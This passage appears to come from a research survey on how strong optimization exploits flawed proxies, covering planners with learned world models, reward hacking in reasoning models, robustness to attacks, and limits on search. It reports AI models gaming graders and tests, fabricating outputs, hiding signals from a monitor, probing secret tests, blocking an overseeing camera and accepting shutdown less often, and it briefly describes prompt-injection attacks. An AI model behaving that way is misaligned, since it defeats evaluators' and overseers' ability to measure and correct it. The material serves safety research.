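On the Wall task, the final plan failed on 52% of the problems that an earlier round had solved. Tian and colleagues ran this test on 13 combinations of world model, task and planner. Seven lost between 14% and 68% of the problems they had solved, and the other six lost at most 8%. One of those six, DINO-WM on the maze task, had no losses in 50 problems. This is consistent with the results of Agrawal and colleagues, who measured almost no gap for the cross-entropy method in the same setting.

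Tian and colleagues also measured how the planner's selection changes during the search. After 10 rounds on Wall, 85% of a difference in predicted cost between two candidates carried over to their actual costs. After 20 rounds, only 44% did, so most of the predicted difference came from the world model's error. Pham and Bera (2026), in *Latent Energy Action Planning with World Models*, describe the same mechanism and conclude that a low predicted distance to the goal isn't enough evidence that a plan will reach it.

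The large decline on Wall comes from a mistake in the public training data, where the agent moves twice as far in the images as in the recorded positions. The world model learned from both and came to underestimate how far an action moves the agent, and the planner exploited this error by choosing actions that were too large. When the researchers corrected the positions and trained the model further, success after 30 rounds rose from 0.39 to 0.82, and the share of lost problems fell from 52% to 5%. So this decline reflects a mistake in one dataset more than a limit of planning in general. But the model's error on ordinary test data had looked normal, and the search exposed the mistake. The losses on Cube, where a robot arm moves a block, were smaller, and Tian and colleagues don't trace them to a similar fault.

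Limiting actions to the range in the training data reduced the share of lost problems from 52% to 37% on Wall. It had no effect on Cube, because the bad plans there mostly combined ordinary actions into sequences that the model mispredicted.

These planners had no guardrails, since their only cost was the distance to the goal, and they failed by not reaching it. Tian and colleagues tried to recognize bad plans from the predicted states, using the predicted cost and several measures of how unusual a state looks. None did much better than guessing. On Wall, the predicted endings of all but one of the bad plans looked as normal as real images from the training data. A guardrail that checks only predicted states would have the same difficulty, because a plan that exploits f can end in harm while f predicts an ordinary, safe scene. The hard constraint that Khattar and colleagues tested on their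 robot arm failed in this way.

The consistency check in the table compares the predicted states with the plan's actions. A small network estimates the total movement needed to get from one predicted state to the next, and if the plan's actions don't add up to that movement, the planner adds a penalty to the cost. The check adds at most about 3% to planning time and nearly doubles success on Wall without any correction of the training data. Stopping the search at its best round gives a lower success rate, 0.56. The check raised success for all seven of the planners with large losses, though for two of them the gain could be chance. It brought no clear benefit to the six others, and success fell from 0.67 to 0.52 for one of them. Developers would therefore have to test a planner before deciding whether to add the check.

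Replanning hides many of these failures because an agent that carries out part of a plan, looks at the result and plans again can recover from a bad start. On Wall, the standard procedure stops each search after 10 rounds, and the agent solves 88% of the problems by its second plan even without the check. Most benchmarks report only results with replanning. On Cube, the check still raised success from 70% with replanning alone to 81%. Replanning also requires the first error to be reversible, so it would do little for the kitchen robot once the oil has spilled.

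## Long reasoning and specification gaming

A language model may consider several approaches in its chain of thought and drop most of them, but it usually has no explicit score to rank them by, unlike LeCun's planner or best-of-n sampling. More reasoning therefore means more optimization only in the looser sense that the model has more chances to find and choose an exploit.

A model that reasons for longer has more chances to notice a way to game its task, but also more chances to decide against it. Suppose an agent has to repair a program until it passes a set of tests, but could edit the tests instead, and each 1,000 tokens of reasoning give it a 5% chance of noticing this. It then notices in about 10% of runs with 2,000 tokens and 56% of runs with 16,000. If it edits the tests half the time when it notices, the rate of gaming rises from 5% to 28%. But if the longer reasoning also leads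 it to consider what the user wanted, and it then edits the tests only a tenth of the time when it notices, the rate is 5.6%, hardly more than with short reasoning. These numbers are invented, but both outcomes are plausible, and only experiments can settle how longer reasoning affects the rate of gaming.

Most of the available experiments don't isolate the effect of reasoning length on specification gaming. Reinforcement learning may have taught a model to exploit graders, a more capable model may be better at finding exploits, and longer reasoning may give any model more time to find them. These causes usually occur together, because developers use reinforcement learning to teach models to reason at length, and the resulting models are also more capable. To isolate the effect of reasoning length, researchers have to run the same model at different effort levels, which control how much it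 reasons.

### Training and capability

Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026), in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, built eight settings in which a model can score well by doing something nobody wants. In one, the model has to summarize several articles, but one of the files is empty. According to the prompt, a program will check only loosely that every answer is present and correctly formatted. Claude Sonnet 3.7 read the program and made up a summary of the missing article. In another setting, a sales agent is short of its quota on the last day of the quarter and can reach it only by recording an invalid sale.

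Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues ran these tests on four pairs of open-weight models. In each pair, the developer had made one model by training the other further, partly with reinforcement learning, on data such as mathematics and coding problems. The model with the extra training gamed more often in all four pairs, with relative increases of 32% to 170%. The average increase was 301% in the coding settings and 43% in the rest. The researchers suggest that the increase may be larger in coding settings because so much of the training involved code.

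In three of the pairs, the original model didn't reason at length, so the training also changed how much the model reasoned. The fourth pair consisted of two versions of a model called OLMo that both reasoned at length, and it had the smallest increase. Reasoning itself could therefore account for part of the larger increases. But the developers had trained the earlier OLMo version on reasoning written by two of the other models in the study, QwQ and DeepSeek R1, so it may have learned some of their behavior. Capability also plays a part, since some of the original models couldn't get far enough in the article task to cheat.

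*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) found a larger gap between two models that DeepSeek built on the same base. The models could use a command line and edit files to complete tasks with several steps, such as searching a log or training a small predictive model. DeepSeek-V3, which the company tuned mainly on examples, took an illegitimate shortcut in 0.6% of runs. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which it trained by reinforcement learning directly from the base model, did so in 13.9%. The models share an architecture and their initial training, but Thaman points out that everything after that differs, so the gap can't be attributed to reinforcement learning alone. Claude Sonnet 4.5 took no shortcuts on the same tasks. Developers typically use reinforcement learning on models of this kind too, so it doesn't inevitably lead to a high rate of shortcuts.

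Training also helps to explain why a model would exploit a grader that can't reward it. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), by the AI evaluation organisation METR, describes how OpenAI's reasoning model o3 cheated on tests of its ability to do software and AI research. The model receives no reward for its score on these tests, so METR reads the cheating as evidence that o3 learned to cheat earlier, in training environments that resembled the tests. On this account, most of the optimization happened before anyone used the model, and its reasoning at inference follows a habit learned in training.

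Developers can penalize a model in training whenever a monitor catches it cheating, but then the monitor becomes a proxy. METR warns that the model may learn to cheat in ways the monitor misses, and cites some experiments in which strong training pressure had this result. METR prefers using the monitor to find flaws in the scoring program and then fixing them.

Capability is harder to separate from training because developers rarely change one without the other. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) tested eight models on coding tasks from two existing benchmarks, with the tests altered to contradict the written instructions so that a model could pass only by cheating. For example, if a function should return 2 for a certain input, the altered test might expect 3. The researchers told the models to follow the instructions and, if the tests were flawed, to stop and explain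 why.

Zhong and colleagues found that GPT-5, the strongest model they tried, cheated on 76% of the tasks drawn from real software projects with one value altered, but on only 2.9% of short, self-contained problems. More capable models generally cheated more, but newer Claude models cheated less than the older Claude Sonnet 3.7, so greater capability doesn't have to bring more gaming. The high rates are partly due to the test design, in which only an exploit can reach the score, and they don't predict how often the same models cheat when an honest solution exists. Every reasoning model ran at medium effort or with a budget of 4,096 tokens, so the results don't show how reasoning length affects cheating.

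Thaman writes that Palisade Research, another group that tests AI systems, reported similar behaviour in reasoning models that played chess, including o1-preview and DeepSeek R1. This is further evidence that reasoning models game specifications outside coding, but comparing models can't show whether longer reasoning was the cause.

### Searching against a grader

An agent with tools can often get a score for its attempts by running the grader or reading its code. It can then try an idea, check the result and revise, which is much closer to an explicit search than a chain of thought alone, which has no score.

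In one of METR's tests, o3 had to write a fast kernel, a small program for a graphics chip. The grader timed the kernel and compared its output with a known correct answer. o3's program found and returned the answer that the grader had already computed. It also switched off a step that the grader needed for accurate timing, so it seemed to run almost instantly and scored close to perfect on the proxy, even though it was useless as a kernel.

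METR found cheating in 0.7% of o3's runs on HCAST, a broad suite of tasks, and in about 30% of its runs on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, a rate more than 43 times as high. On one RE-Bench task, o3 eventually cheated in every run. The agent could see the whole scoring function in RE-Bench, which may have made it easier to bypass and prompted the agent to try. But the RE-Bench tasks may also be harder, and they use different supporting software. METR may also have missed more cheating on HCAST, where it relied on another model to flag suspicious runs, while on RE-Bench staff read every run of a task family once they had found cheating in it.

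Zhong and colleagues give cleaner evidence about access to the grader because they changed the access and kept the tasks the same. When they hid the tests, successful cheating fell almost to zero, but the models also did worse on the ordinary versions of the tasks. When models could read the tests but not change them, performance on the ordinary versions recovered and some cheating remained. Some models wrote code that recognized a particular test and returned the expected value.

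Zhong and colleagues also compared allowing a single submission with allowing up to ten, with feedback about failed tests between attempts. Allowing more submissions raised the average pass rate on ordinary tasks from 80% to 83%, and the cheating rate on one set of impossible tasks from 33% to 38%. Of these experiments, this is probably the closest to adding search against a proxy while holding the model fixed, and the effect is modest. The extra attempts may help a model find an exploit, but they suggest models may also be more inclined to cheat after honest attempts have failed.

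Instructions not to cheat have reduced cheating much more in some tests than in others. GPT-5's cheating rate on the contradictory versions of short coding problems fell from 92% under a loose prompt to 1% under the strictest one, while o3's fell from over 85% to 33%. On one of METR's tasks, asking o3 not to cheat made almost no difference. It planned to cheat in 14 of 20 runs even when the prompt presented the task as helping scientists with research that had real consequences. In *BAITBENCH* (2026), where seven recent agents could take planted shortcuts in small machine-learning tasks, 57.1% of runs counted as reward hacking. Prompts that stressed valid methods lowered this rate by only 6.2 percentage points, and the agents often submitted exploits that they had recognized as invalid.

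The strictest prompt in *ImpossibleBench* may have worked so well because it gave the model the option to stop and report the flawed tests. When the researchers also let models end a task by asking for human help, GPT-5's cheating rate on one set of software tasks fell from 54% to 9%, and o3's from 49% to 12%. This reduced cheating much less in Claude Opus 4.1. Removing shortcuts from the environment can also reduce cheating. Thaman did this, for instance by blocking access to a folder of the grader's files, and cut the exploit rate by 88% without lowering success on the tasks.

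Cheating can also make it hard to tell how capable a model is. METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, and detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same software. In one task, the model hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to learn about the secret tests. METR wanted to estimate the model's *time horizon*, the length of task, measured by how long people need for it, that the model completes half the time. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, it used over 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a full day. The answer depends on how the evaluators score the runs in which the model cheated:

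| Treatment of cheating runs | Time horizon, in hours | 95% confidence interval, in hours |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 | 5 to 40 |
| Discard | 71 | 13 to 11,400 |
| Count as successes | over 270 | not given |

The proxy here is the score that counts cheating as success, which is more than twenty times the usual estimate. Discarding the cheating runs leaves no data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate, so it isn't a neutral compromise. METR doesn't consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. Based on other benchmarks and the long-term trend, it thinks the model's real ability isn't far beyond that of its best competitors. The evaluation shows that gaming can badly distort a measurement, but it doesn't show whether GPT-5.6 Sol would have cheated less with less reasoning.

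### The same model at different effort levels

Few experiments appear to measure gaming in the same model at several effort levels. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues ran the main one, testing six models at low and high effort in their eight settings. They gave the two Claude models and Gemini 2.5 Pro a budget of 2,480 reasoning tokens for low effort and 16,000 for high effort. For Gemini 3 Pro and the OpenAI models, they used the developers' low and high effort levels.

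All six models gamed more often at high effort, though the error bars overlapped for three of them. If effort made no difference and the models were independent, the chance of all six increasing would be 1 in 64. The models aren't fully independent, since they all faced the same eight settings, but the result is still evidence of a small average increase. The effect was largest in the OpenAI models.

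Results varied a lot around this average. Every model had at least one setting in which more reasoning made it game less. In the sales setting, the two Claude models recorded invalid sales less often when they reasoned more, while o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro did so more often. The Claude models also gamed at least as often with reasoning switched off as at either effort level. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues had anticipated that more reasoning could either reduce or increase gaming. It might lead a model that exploits a task on impulse to reconsider, or help a model that exploits tasks deliberately find more exploits.

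Even this comparison doesn't isolate length perfectly. Developers don't publish how their effort settings work, so a higher setting may change more than the number of tokens. All six models also date from 2025, and the budgets differ by a factor of only about six. An agent that works for hours might behave differently.

In a long task, the number of steps matters as well as the amount of reasoning at each one. Thaman chained tasks so that each needed the output of the one before, and found an average exploit rate of 8.1% for chains of five. A constant 1.7% chance of an exploit per task would be enough to produce that figure. So an agent may cheat more often in longer jobs because it has more opportunities, without becoming more inclined to cheat as it goes.

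An exploit can also take fewer steps than doing the task honestly. One of Thaman's tasks was to retrieve certain records from a large log, which takes about eight steps without cheating. o3 listed the files in its folder, found one that belonged to the grader and copied the answers from it in two steps. *ImpossibleBench* fits this pattern, since models cheated more often on the impossible versions of easier tasks. Zhong and colleagues suggest that difficult software tasks may take a long time to understand even for a model that intends to cheat. A smaller budget would therefore stop exploits that take a lot of work to find, but it might push a model toward easy exploits if it can no longer finish the task honestly.

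### Reasoning as a defence

Longer reasoning can also protect a model from other people's exploits. *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (Zaremba et al., 2025), an OpenAI study, tested attacks on o1-preview and o1-mini at different levels of inference compute. In one attack, the model has to solve an arithmetic problem, with instructions to ignore the text inside a marked area. The attacker fills that area with examples of wrong answers, such as 42 for every problem. The attack succeeded more often with more examples, but for any fixed number of examples, its success rate fell toward zero as the model reasoned more.

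The same happened when the researchers hid instructions in a web page to make the model output a particular word. Neither model had been trained against these attacks. In a few cases, a little extra reasoning at first made an attack more successful. The researchers think the model needed the extra reasoning to do what the attacker wanted, such as multiplying the correct answer by seven.

They also asked 40 people to try to get prohibited material from o1-preview at five levels of compute, without telling them which level they faced. The testers needed an average of 11.0 attempts at the lowest level and 22.6 at the highest, with little difference among the three levels in between. When the researchers tried successful prompts at other levels, 36% worked at the lowest level and 19% at the highest.

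The benefit was much less clear when the rules were ambiguous. In another test, an attacking program had up to 25 attempts to get information relevant to a harmful request. It succeeded within a few attempts at every level of compute, often by removing any sign of bad intent and asking a general question about the same subject. Zaremba and colleagues attribute this to a mismatch between the grader, which counted such answers as harmful, and the model's policy, which may allow them. They compare the model to a judge and the written rules to the law. More time to think helps a judge apply a clear law but doesn't close loopholes in it.

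This comparison bears on Bengio's worry about small ambiguities in safety instructions. The results from Zaremba and colleagues are good evidence that reasoning over a clear written rule makes a model follow it more reliably, even on unusual inputs, but they don't show that reasoning helps when the rule has a gap. They also concern a model defending against an outside attacker, whereas a model that games its own task uses its reasoning to find the exploit. The same model could therefore become harder to trick and slightly more prone to gaming as its reasoning budget grows.

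*Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* (Wu, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) found that more reasoning also made smaller open models more robust, but only if attackers couldn't see the chain of thought. When attackers could see it, more reasoning consistently made the models less robust. One likely reason is that a longer visible text has more places where prohibited material or a secret can appear, even if the final answer is a refusal.

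Training affects how much the extra reasoning helps. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) reports that inference compute adds more robustness to models that are already fairly robust, and that the benefit is greater when the attacked inputs resemble the training data. A developer therefore can't count on long reasoning to make up for weak safety training. The paper doesn't test specification gaming, but if the same is true there, the effect of a larger reasoning budget would also depend on the model's training.

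### Errors that grow with reasoning length

Longer reasoning can also make a model's answers worse without any gaming. In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) looked for tasks where this happens and identified five kinds of failure. In some experiments they asked the model for a particular amount of reasoning, and in others they sampled five answers to each question and compared the shorter ones with the longer ones. Only the experiments with a set budget show the effect of extra reasoning, because a model may also write more when it is already struggling with a question.

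In one task, the prompt mentions an apple and an orange, adds some irrelevant probabilities, and asks how many fruits there are. Claude Opus 4 was almost always right with little or no reasoning, but its accuracy fell to between 85% and 90% as its reasoning budget rose. It often reached the simple answer and then went back to the irrelevant numbers. This is distraction rather than a Goodhart effect, because the wrong answer doesn't score better than the right one on any measure the model is trying to maximize.

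Models also failed when researchers made an easy question look like a famous puzzle. The researchers described the birthday paradox, which concerns the chance that two people in a room share a birthday, and then asked how many rooms there were. Models often recognized the puzzle and tried to apply its complicated solution. Familiar wording was probably a good sign of which method to use in training, but it wasn't in this unusual case. This resembles an extremal Goodhart effect, except that the models weren't selecting outputs by how familiar they looked.

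The failure closest to a Goodhart effect came from a task in which models predicted students' grades from facts about their lives. Hours of study were the best predictor, with a correlation of 0.73. As Claude Opus 4 reasoned more, it relied less on study and more on sleep and stress, and its predictions became less accurate. The model may have used plausibility as a proxy for accuracy. Longer reasoning can produce more explanations that sound sensible, and a model that chooses among them by how sensible they sound may favor ones that predict poorly. Gema and colleagues didn't test this mechanism. Giving the model a few examples of real students with their grades largely solved the problem, which would make sense if the examples gave it a better guide than plausibility.

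The remaining two failures don't fit the pattern. On logic puzzles with many clues, models tended to second-guess themselves more and test possibilities without focus in longer answers. Accuracy clearly fell with length when the researchers compared short and long answers to the same puzzle, but the results were mixed when they set the reasoning budget. In a test of attitudes to being shut down, Claude Sonnet 4 chose the response that accepted shutdown 60% of the time with little reasoning and 47% with a lot. OpenAI's o3 moved slightly the other way, from 72% to 76%, and DeepSeek R1 hardly changed. A stated wish to keep running could matter for safety, but Claude wasn't gaming any measure by expressing it, and it often questioned whether the preference was real.

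These tasks are also unusual by design. On several standard sets of arithmetic problems, accuracy stayed high however long the models reasoned.

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked whether long reasoning leads models to pursue a wrong goal consistently or just makes their mistakes more random. They gave models the same task at least 30 times and split the error into two parts:

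error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far the average result is from the correct one, and variance is how much the results differ between attempts. A model's *error-incoherence* is the share of its error that comes from variance. Suppose two coding agents each fail 40% of the tests for a program on average. One always fails the same tests, so all its error is bias and its incoherence is 0. The other has a 40% chance of failing each test on every attempt, so its squared bias is 0.16, its variance is 0.24, and its incoherence is 0.24 / (0.16 + 0.24) = 0.6.

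The longer the models reasoned, or the more actions they took, the more incoherent their errors were. This was partly because harder questions need more reasoning, but it also held among answers to the same question. Answers of above-median length were about as accurate as shorter ones, but their errors varied more. When Hägele and colleagues raised the reasoning budget, accuracy improved and incoherence fell slightly for every model except Claude Sonnet 4. Long reasoning is therefore a sign of inconsistent errors, but a larger reasoning budget doesn't generally cause them, perhaps because the model can use it to correct itself.

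These results count against the idea that more reasoning makes a model consistently pursue some wrong goal of its own. They provide much less evidence about specification gaming, since Hägele and colleagues believe their tasks had no serious flaws in their objectives. Their coding experiment also couldn't have detected successful gaming, because it counted any agent that passed the tests as correct, even one that tricked them. The researchers worry that when an objective is badly specified, the resulting error will come to dominate as more capable models make fewer mistakes of other kinds.

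## Limits on candidate count, search depth and planning horizon

The most direct way to weaken a search is to cap it. An engineer can limit the *candidate count*, the number of letters or movements the system compares before it picks one; the *search depth*, the number of steps ahead a planner simulates; or the *horizon*, the span of future time whose consequences count in the objective.

Selecting one of n candidates can make any given output at most n times as likely as it would be without selection. Limiting search depth to k steps means the planner runs its world model at most k times in a row, so prediction errors can build up over only k steps. With a short planning horizon, the system gains nothing from results that come after the horizon, so it has no reason to prepare an exploit now for use after that point. Search depth and planning horizon can differ widely. A chess program may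 simulate six moves and still play for a win forty moves away, because it rates the positions it reaches by their chance of winning.

### Choosing the number of candidates

A cap on candidates works best near the hacking threshold. Khalaf and colleagues offer a theorem about how the true reward turns and a procedure for finding the turning point. They rank a model's possible answers by proxy score. Let r(u) be the average true reward of answers at rank u, from 0 at the bottom to 1 at the top. Best-of-n multiplies the probability of an answer at rank u by nuⁿ⁻¹, so the average true reward of the chosen answer is

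f(n) = ∫₀¹ r(u) · nuⁿ⁻¹ du

Raising n, the number of candidates, shifts probability from lower-ranked candidates to higher-ranked ones. According to the theorem, as n increases, the expected true reward f either moves in one direction throughout or changes direction exactly once. The theorem requires that the true reward is bounded and that the search method shifts probability toward higher ranks in a regular way, as best-of-n does.

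The condition on the true reward is too weak. Suppose letters are worth 0 in the bottom half of the ranking, 1 from there to the 99th percentile, 0 above that, and 1 again in the top one in 10,000. The highest-ranked of six letters is then worth 0.93 on average, the highest-ranked of 500 about 0.06, and the highest-ranked of 50,000 about 0.99. This reward is bounded, yet f changes direction twice. The conclusion holds if r(u) changes direction at most once as the rank rises. That is a reasonable guess for many reward models, but a developer would have to check it.

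When the conclusion holds, Khalaf and colleagues tell the four possible patterns apart by how the true reward changes with rank at the two ends of the ranking:

| True reward as n grows | Among the lowest-ranked answers | Among the highest-ranked answers |
|---|---|---|
| Rises throughout | Improves with rank | Improves with rank |
| Rises, then falls (reward hacking) | Improves with rank | Worsens with rank |
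| Falls, then rises ("reward grokking") | Worsens with rank | Improves with rank |
| Falls throughout | Worsens with rank | Worsens with rank |

The top of the ranking determines what a very large search achieves, but the bottom is a weaker guide to what a small search achieves. A search with one candidate gives every rank equal weight, and whether adding a second candidate helps depends on the whole ranking.

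The least familiar pattern is for quality to fall and then rise as the search grows. This could happen if a reward model gives high scores to letters that cite the law, and most of these letters cite it wrongly, but the few that cite it correctly score highest. The highest-scoring of four letters might then be worse than a plain letter, while the highest-scoring of 1,000 might be excellent. A developer who tested only small searches would see the fall in quality and give up too early.

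The procedure, called HedgeTune, starts from a sample of answers with both a proxy score and a true reward. It ranks them by proxy score and solves for the n at which one more candidate makes no difference:

∫₀¹ r(u) (1 + n ln u) uⁿ⁻¹ du = 0

The factor 1 + n ln u is positive above a certain rank and negative below it. With 16 candidates, that rank is 0.94, so adding another candidate makes answers in the top 6% more likely and all others less likely. At the hacking threshold, this shift in probability leaves the average true reward unchanged.

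Khalaf and colleagues first tested the idea on 60,000 answers that a language model wrote to a single prompt. They set the true reward equal to the proxy score except among the top-scoring answers, where they made it fall as the score rose. HedgeTune found the resulting peaks in true reward. When the decline affected only the top 5% of answers, a tuned search that sometimes passes over the top scorer beat plain best-of-n by about 10% from roughly 50 candidates onward. Because the researchers built in the decline, the test shows that HedgeTune can recover a known threshold, but not how often real proxies have one.

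Their other experiment used small proxies trained on a gold model's preferences, with a quarter of the labels flipped in some runs. Each proxy scored 12,600 answers to each of 800 prompts. When the true reward rose and then fell as the number of candidates grew, the researchers could find the best number. When a proxy conflicted with the true reward from the start, it was best not to search at all.

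All of this requires samples of the true reward from the ranks where the search finds its top scorers. The best of 1,000 letters comes from the top 0.3% of the ranking 95% of the time, so a developer would learn almost nothing about its true reward from ratings of 100 random letters. It would be better to score 100,000 letters with the proxy and have people rate mostly those near the top. Khalaf and colleagues suggest that a stronger but slower reward model, or a language model acting as judge, could supply the true rewards, though the threshold would then be only as reliable as that model's ratings. The threshold also applies to only one proxy, one base distribution and one mix of prompts, and changing any of them requires new ratings.

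HedgeTune also maximizes an average, which may not be what people want when bad outputs are very harmful. In the earlier example with one worthless exploit per 1,000 letters, the average peaks near 31 candidates, where about 3% of tenants receive the exploit. If an exploit did 100 times as much harm as a perfect letter does good, the best number of candidates would be two. The ratings therefore have to reflect how harmful a bad output is, as well as how often one occurs.

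### Whether anyone can locate the threshold in advance

Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue in *Take Goodhart Seriously* that nobody can locate the point where optimization becomes harmful before reaching it. They start from results on heavy-tailed errors by El-Mhamdi and Hoang and by others. They reason that because people can't write down the true goal of a general-purpose AI system as a mathematical function, people can't know how the errors are distributed or tell in advance whether strong optimization will help or harm. They consider harm the plausible default, since a proxy leaves many things unconstrained and the errors can grow along any of them. They conclude that developers need a principled limit on optimization, such as stopping training early with a safety margin or restricting model size.

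HedgeTune needs judgements of results, not a formula for the goal. A tenant can report whether the boiler works, and a housing lawyer can judge a letter, although neither could write the function that Maier and colleagues have in mind. With enough such judgements, a developer can estimate r(u) near the top of the ranking and see whether it falls. So for tasks where people can judge the results and survive the bad ones, I think it is too quick to conclude that the threshold is unknowable because the goal can't be written down.

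The argument is much stronger when raters can't recognize a bad output or when a single failure would be irreversible. In the first case, the ratings are themselves a proxy, and calibration finds only the point where the ratings start to fall. In the second, nobody can collect a sample of failures. The two papers also study different kinds of optimization. Khalaf and colleagues select among the outputs of a fixed model, so they can sample in advance from the same distribution that the search will use. Maier and colleagues study training, which changes the model and can produce behaviour that no earlier sample contained.

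However, their remedy has the same weakness as the calibration they rule out. If the breaking point is unknown, nobody can tell whether a given safety margin stops short of it. A tighter limit is still more likely to be safe than a looser one, but the argument doesn't show how tight the limit should be.

### Why a shorter search can find a better plan

A planner's world model is never exact, and its mistakes accumulate. If each predicted step of the kitchen robot's plan has a 95% chance of being right, the whole prediction is right about 60% of the time for a ten-step plan and about 8% of the time for a 50-step plan.

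*The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy* (Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues, 2015) explains the benefit of shorter planning as avoiding overfitting. The agent estimates from data how the world responds to its actions, then computes the best policy for that estimated world. A reward t steps away counts γᵗ times as much as an immediate one, where the *discount factor* γ is between 0 and 1. The agent effectively looks about 1/(1 − γ) steps ahead, or 10 steps when γ is 0.9 and 100 when it is 0.99. Its performance is judged with a fixed factor, γₑ, but it may plan with a smaller one, which shortens the horizon in its planning objective. The equivalent in tree search is a cap on depth.

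When the discount factor γ is 0, only the immediate reward matters, so the agent's estimate of where actions lead can't affect its choice. As γ rises, more policies could be optimal, depending on where actions actually lead. Jiang and colleagues prove that the set of such policies never shrinks as γ grows. When this set is large and the agent has little data, it is likely to pick a policy that looks best because of errors in its estimates, just as a flexible statistical model fits the noise in a small sample.

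They also prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the loss compared with the best possible policy is no more than

R(γₑ − γ) / [(1 − γₑ)(1 − γ)] + [2R / (1 − γ)²] · √[ln(2SAP/δ) / 2n]

Here R is the largest reward, S and A are the numbers of states and actions, P is the number of policies that could be optimal at γ, and n is the number of times the agent has tried each action in each state. The first term is the loss from planning over too short a horizon, which vanishes when γ reaches γₑ. The second term is the loss from an inaccurate model, which grows with γ and shrinks as the agent collects data. The sum can be smallest at an intermediate value of γ.

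The formula explains the tradeoff but is far too loose to set a limit. With ten states, two actions, 20 trials of each, 95% confidence and γₑ = 0.99, the bound is always at least 99.8% of the largest possible loss.

Jiang and colleagues generated 1,000 small random worlds with ten states and two actions, gave an agent between 5 and 50 short records of experience, and judged its policy using an evaluation discount factor, γₑ, of 0.99. In a typical world, the loss fell and then rose as the planning discount factor, γ, increased. The best γ grew with the amount of data, but its average stayed below about 0.65, equivalent to looking roughly three steps ahead instead of 100. These worlds favour short plans because their random transitions soon scramble the effect of any action. The best depth could be much greater in a setting such as a kitchen, where the effects of actions last longer.

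In another test, the agent had an exact simulator for a game about a rover collecting rocks, but could run only a limited number of simulations before each move. An intermediate search depth always scored highest, and the best depth grew as the number of simulations rose from 5,000 to 20,000 to 100,000. Even with an exact simulator, capping the depth reduced errors from sparse sampling.

Developers can choose the depth from data, much as HedgeTune chooses the number of candidates. Jiang and colleagues split an agent's experience into three parts, planned with a model built from two of them and checked the plan against a model built from the third. Choosing γ this way came close to the best fixed γ at every amount of data. *Certified World Models* (2026) estimates how many steps ahead a learned model can predict reliably. For both versions of the model, the best planning depth was about half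 the estimate: 41 steps for an estimate of 82, and 78 for an estimate of 156. The estimate gives an upper limit on depth without tuning, but planning to that limit did slightly worse than planning to a depth chosen by trial. A test on another control task was inconclusive.

A single cap on depth is also too strict in some states and too loose in others, because the model's accuracy varies. *Learning to Combat Compounding-Error* (2019) describes a method that learns how much error the model accumulates around each state and plans fewer steps ahead where the error is larger. The kitchen robot could then plan many steps ahead when crossing an empty floor, but only one or two near a person.

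These results concern mistakes in the world model f. They give much less reason to expect that a shallow search protects people from a badly written guardrail. If the robot's guardrail ignores the wooden counter, the robot can put the hot pan there even when it searches only one step ahead and predicts that step perfectly.

### Optimizing one step at a time

Limiting the planning horizon is meant to prevent exploits of a flawed objective that take several steps. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) call this multi-step reward hacking in *MONA*. An early action that looks harmless sets up a later one, and neither would earn the high reward alone.

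Ordinary reinforcement learning encourages such schemes because it credits each action with all the rewards that follow it. MONA, which stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, credits an action only with

immediate reward + overseer's approval

where the approval is the overseer's estimate of how much the action helps later on. The overseer can be a person or another model, but must not base the approval on what actually happened next. The agent can still learn long plans, provided that each step looks useful to the overseer. It gains nothing from a plan that works for reasons the overseer doesn't foresee.

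In the first experiment, a language model wrote tests for a programming problem, then wrote a program and was rewarded if it passed those tests. Ordinary training taught the model to write tests that were correct but trivial, such as tests that all had the same expected output, so an almost empty program could pass. The model earned a high reward, but its programs did badly on a separate set of good tests. Training with MONA used the same feedback and led to a lower measured reward, but the programs did better on the good tests.

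In the second, a model rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality and then decided on the loan from the rewritten text alone. A monitor penalized any mention of nationality. The researchers designed the data so that nationality always predicted the right answer, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. Under ordinary training, the model learned to convey nationality through its tone, which got past the monitor. It described a Welsh teacher's finances favourably and an English teacher's identical finances with doubt. When the researchers swapped the nationality labels, this model's decisions got much worse, which confirmed that it was using them, while the MONA model's decisions hardly changed.

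In a third experiment, Farquhar and colleagues varied the number of steps over which an agent optimized. The agent had to push one block into a hole on a grid, after which a camera would detect the block and end the task. It could earn double the reward by first blocking the camera with a block. With accurate approval, an agent that optimized over one step did the task as intended, while agents with long horizons blocked the camera. As the approval became noisier, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task at all, but even with a lot of noise, agents with some horizons performed well without blocking the camera.

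An overseer who judges by results, even simulated ones, restores much of the incentive that the short horizon removed. In the loan task, the researchers also had a frozen copy of the model finish the decision and used the result as the approval. The hidden signals came back, because wording that swayed the frozen copy now earned approval.

MONA doesn't prevent exploits that need only one step. In the programming task, the model could still write a program that recognizes each test and returns the expected output. The method therefore needs steps small enough for an overseer to judge, and nobody knows how small that is for a very capable system. The experiments were designed to contain an exploit, and the two with language models had only two steps each. They are good evidence that the mechanism works as intended but only weak evidence of how much it would help in ordinary training.

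MONA is also a training method, so it changes what a model learns to do but doesn't limit a search that someone later runs with that model. An operator could still put a 50-step planner around a MONA-trained policy. The closest equivalent at inference, which Farquhar and colleagues didn't test, would be a planner that considers only its next action and ranks the options by an overseer's forecast.

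### How the limits leak

A cap on candidates applies to each query separately, so exploits still accumulate over many queries. If one letter in 1,000 is an exploit that outscores everything else, the best of ten letters is an exploit about 1% of the time, so 1,000 queries produce about ten exploits, compared with one if there were no selection. A 1% rate may be tolerable when an exploit is just a worthless letter, but the total matters when a single output could do irreversible harm. Keeping the chance of any such output below 1% over a million queries, with the cap at ten, would require exploits to be rarer than one in a billion letters. The cap also doesn't limit selection across queries, so a user who runs best-of-ten 100 times and keeps the highest-scoring letter has run best-of-1,000.

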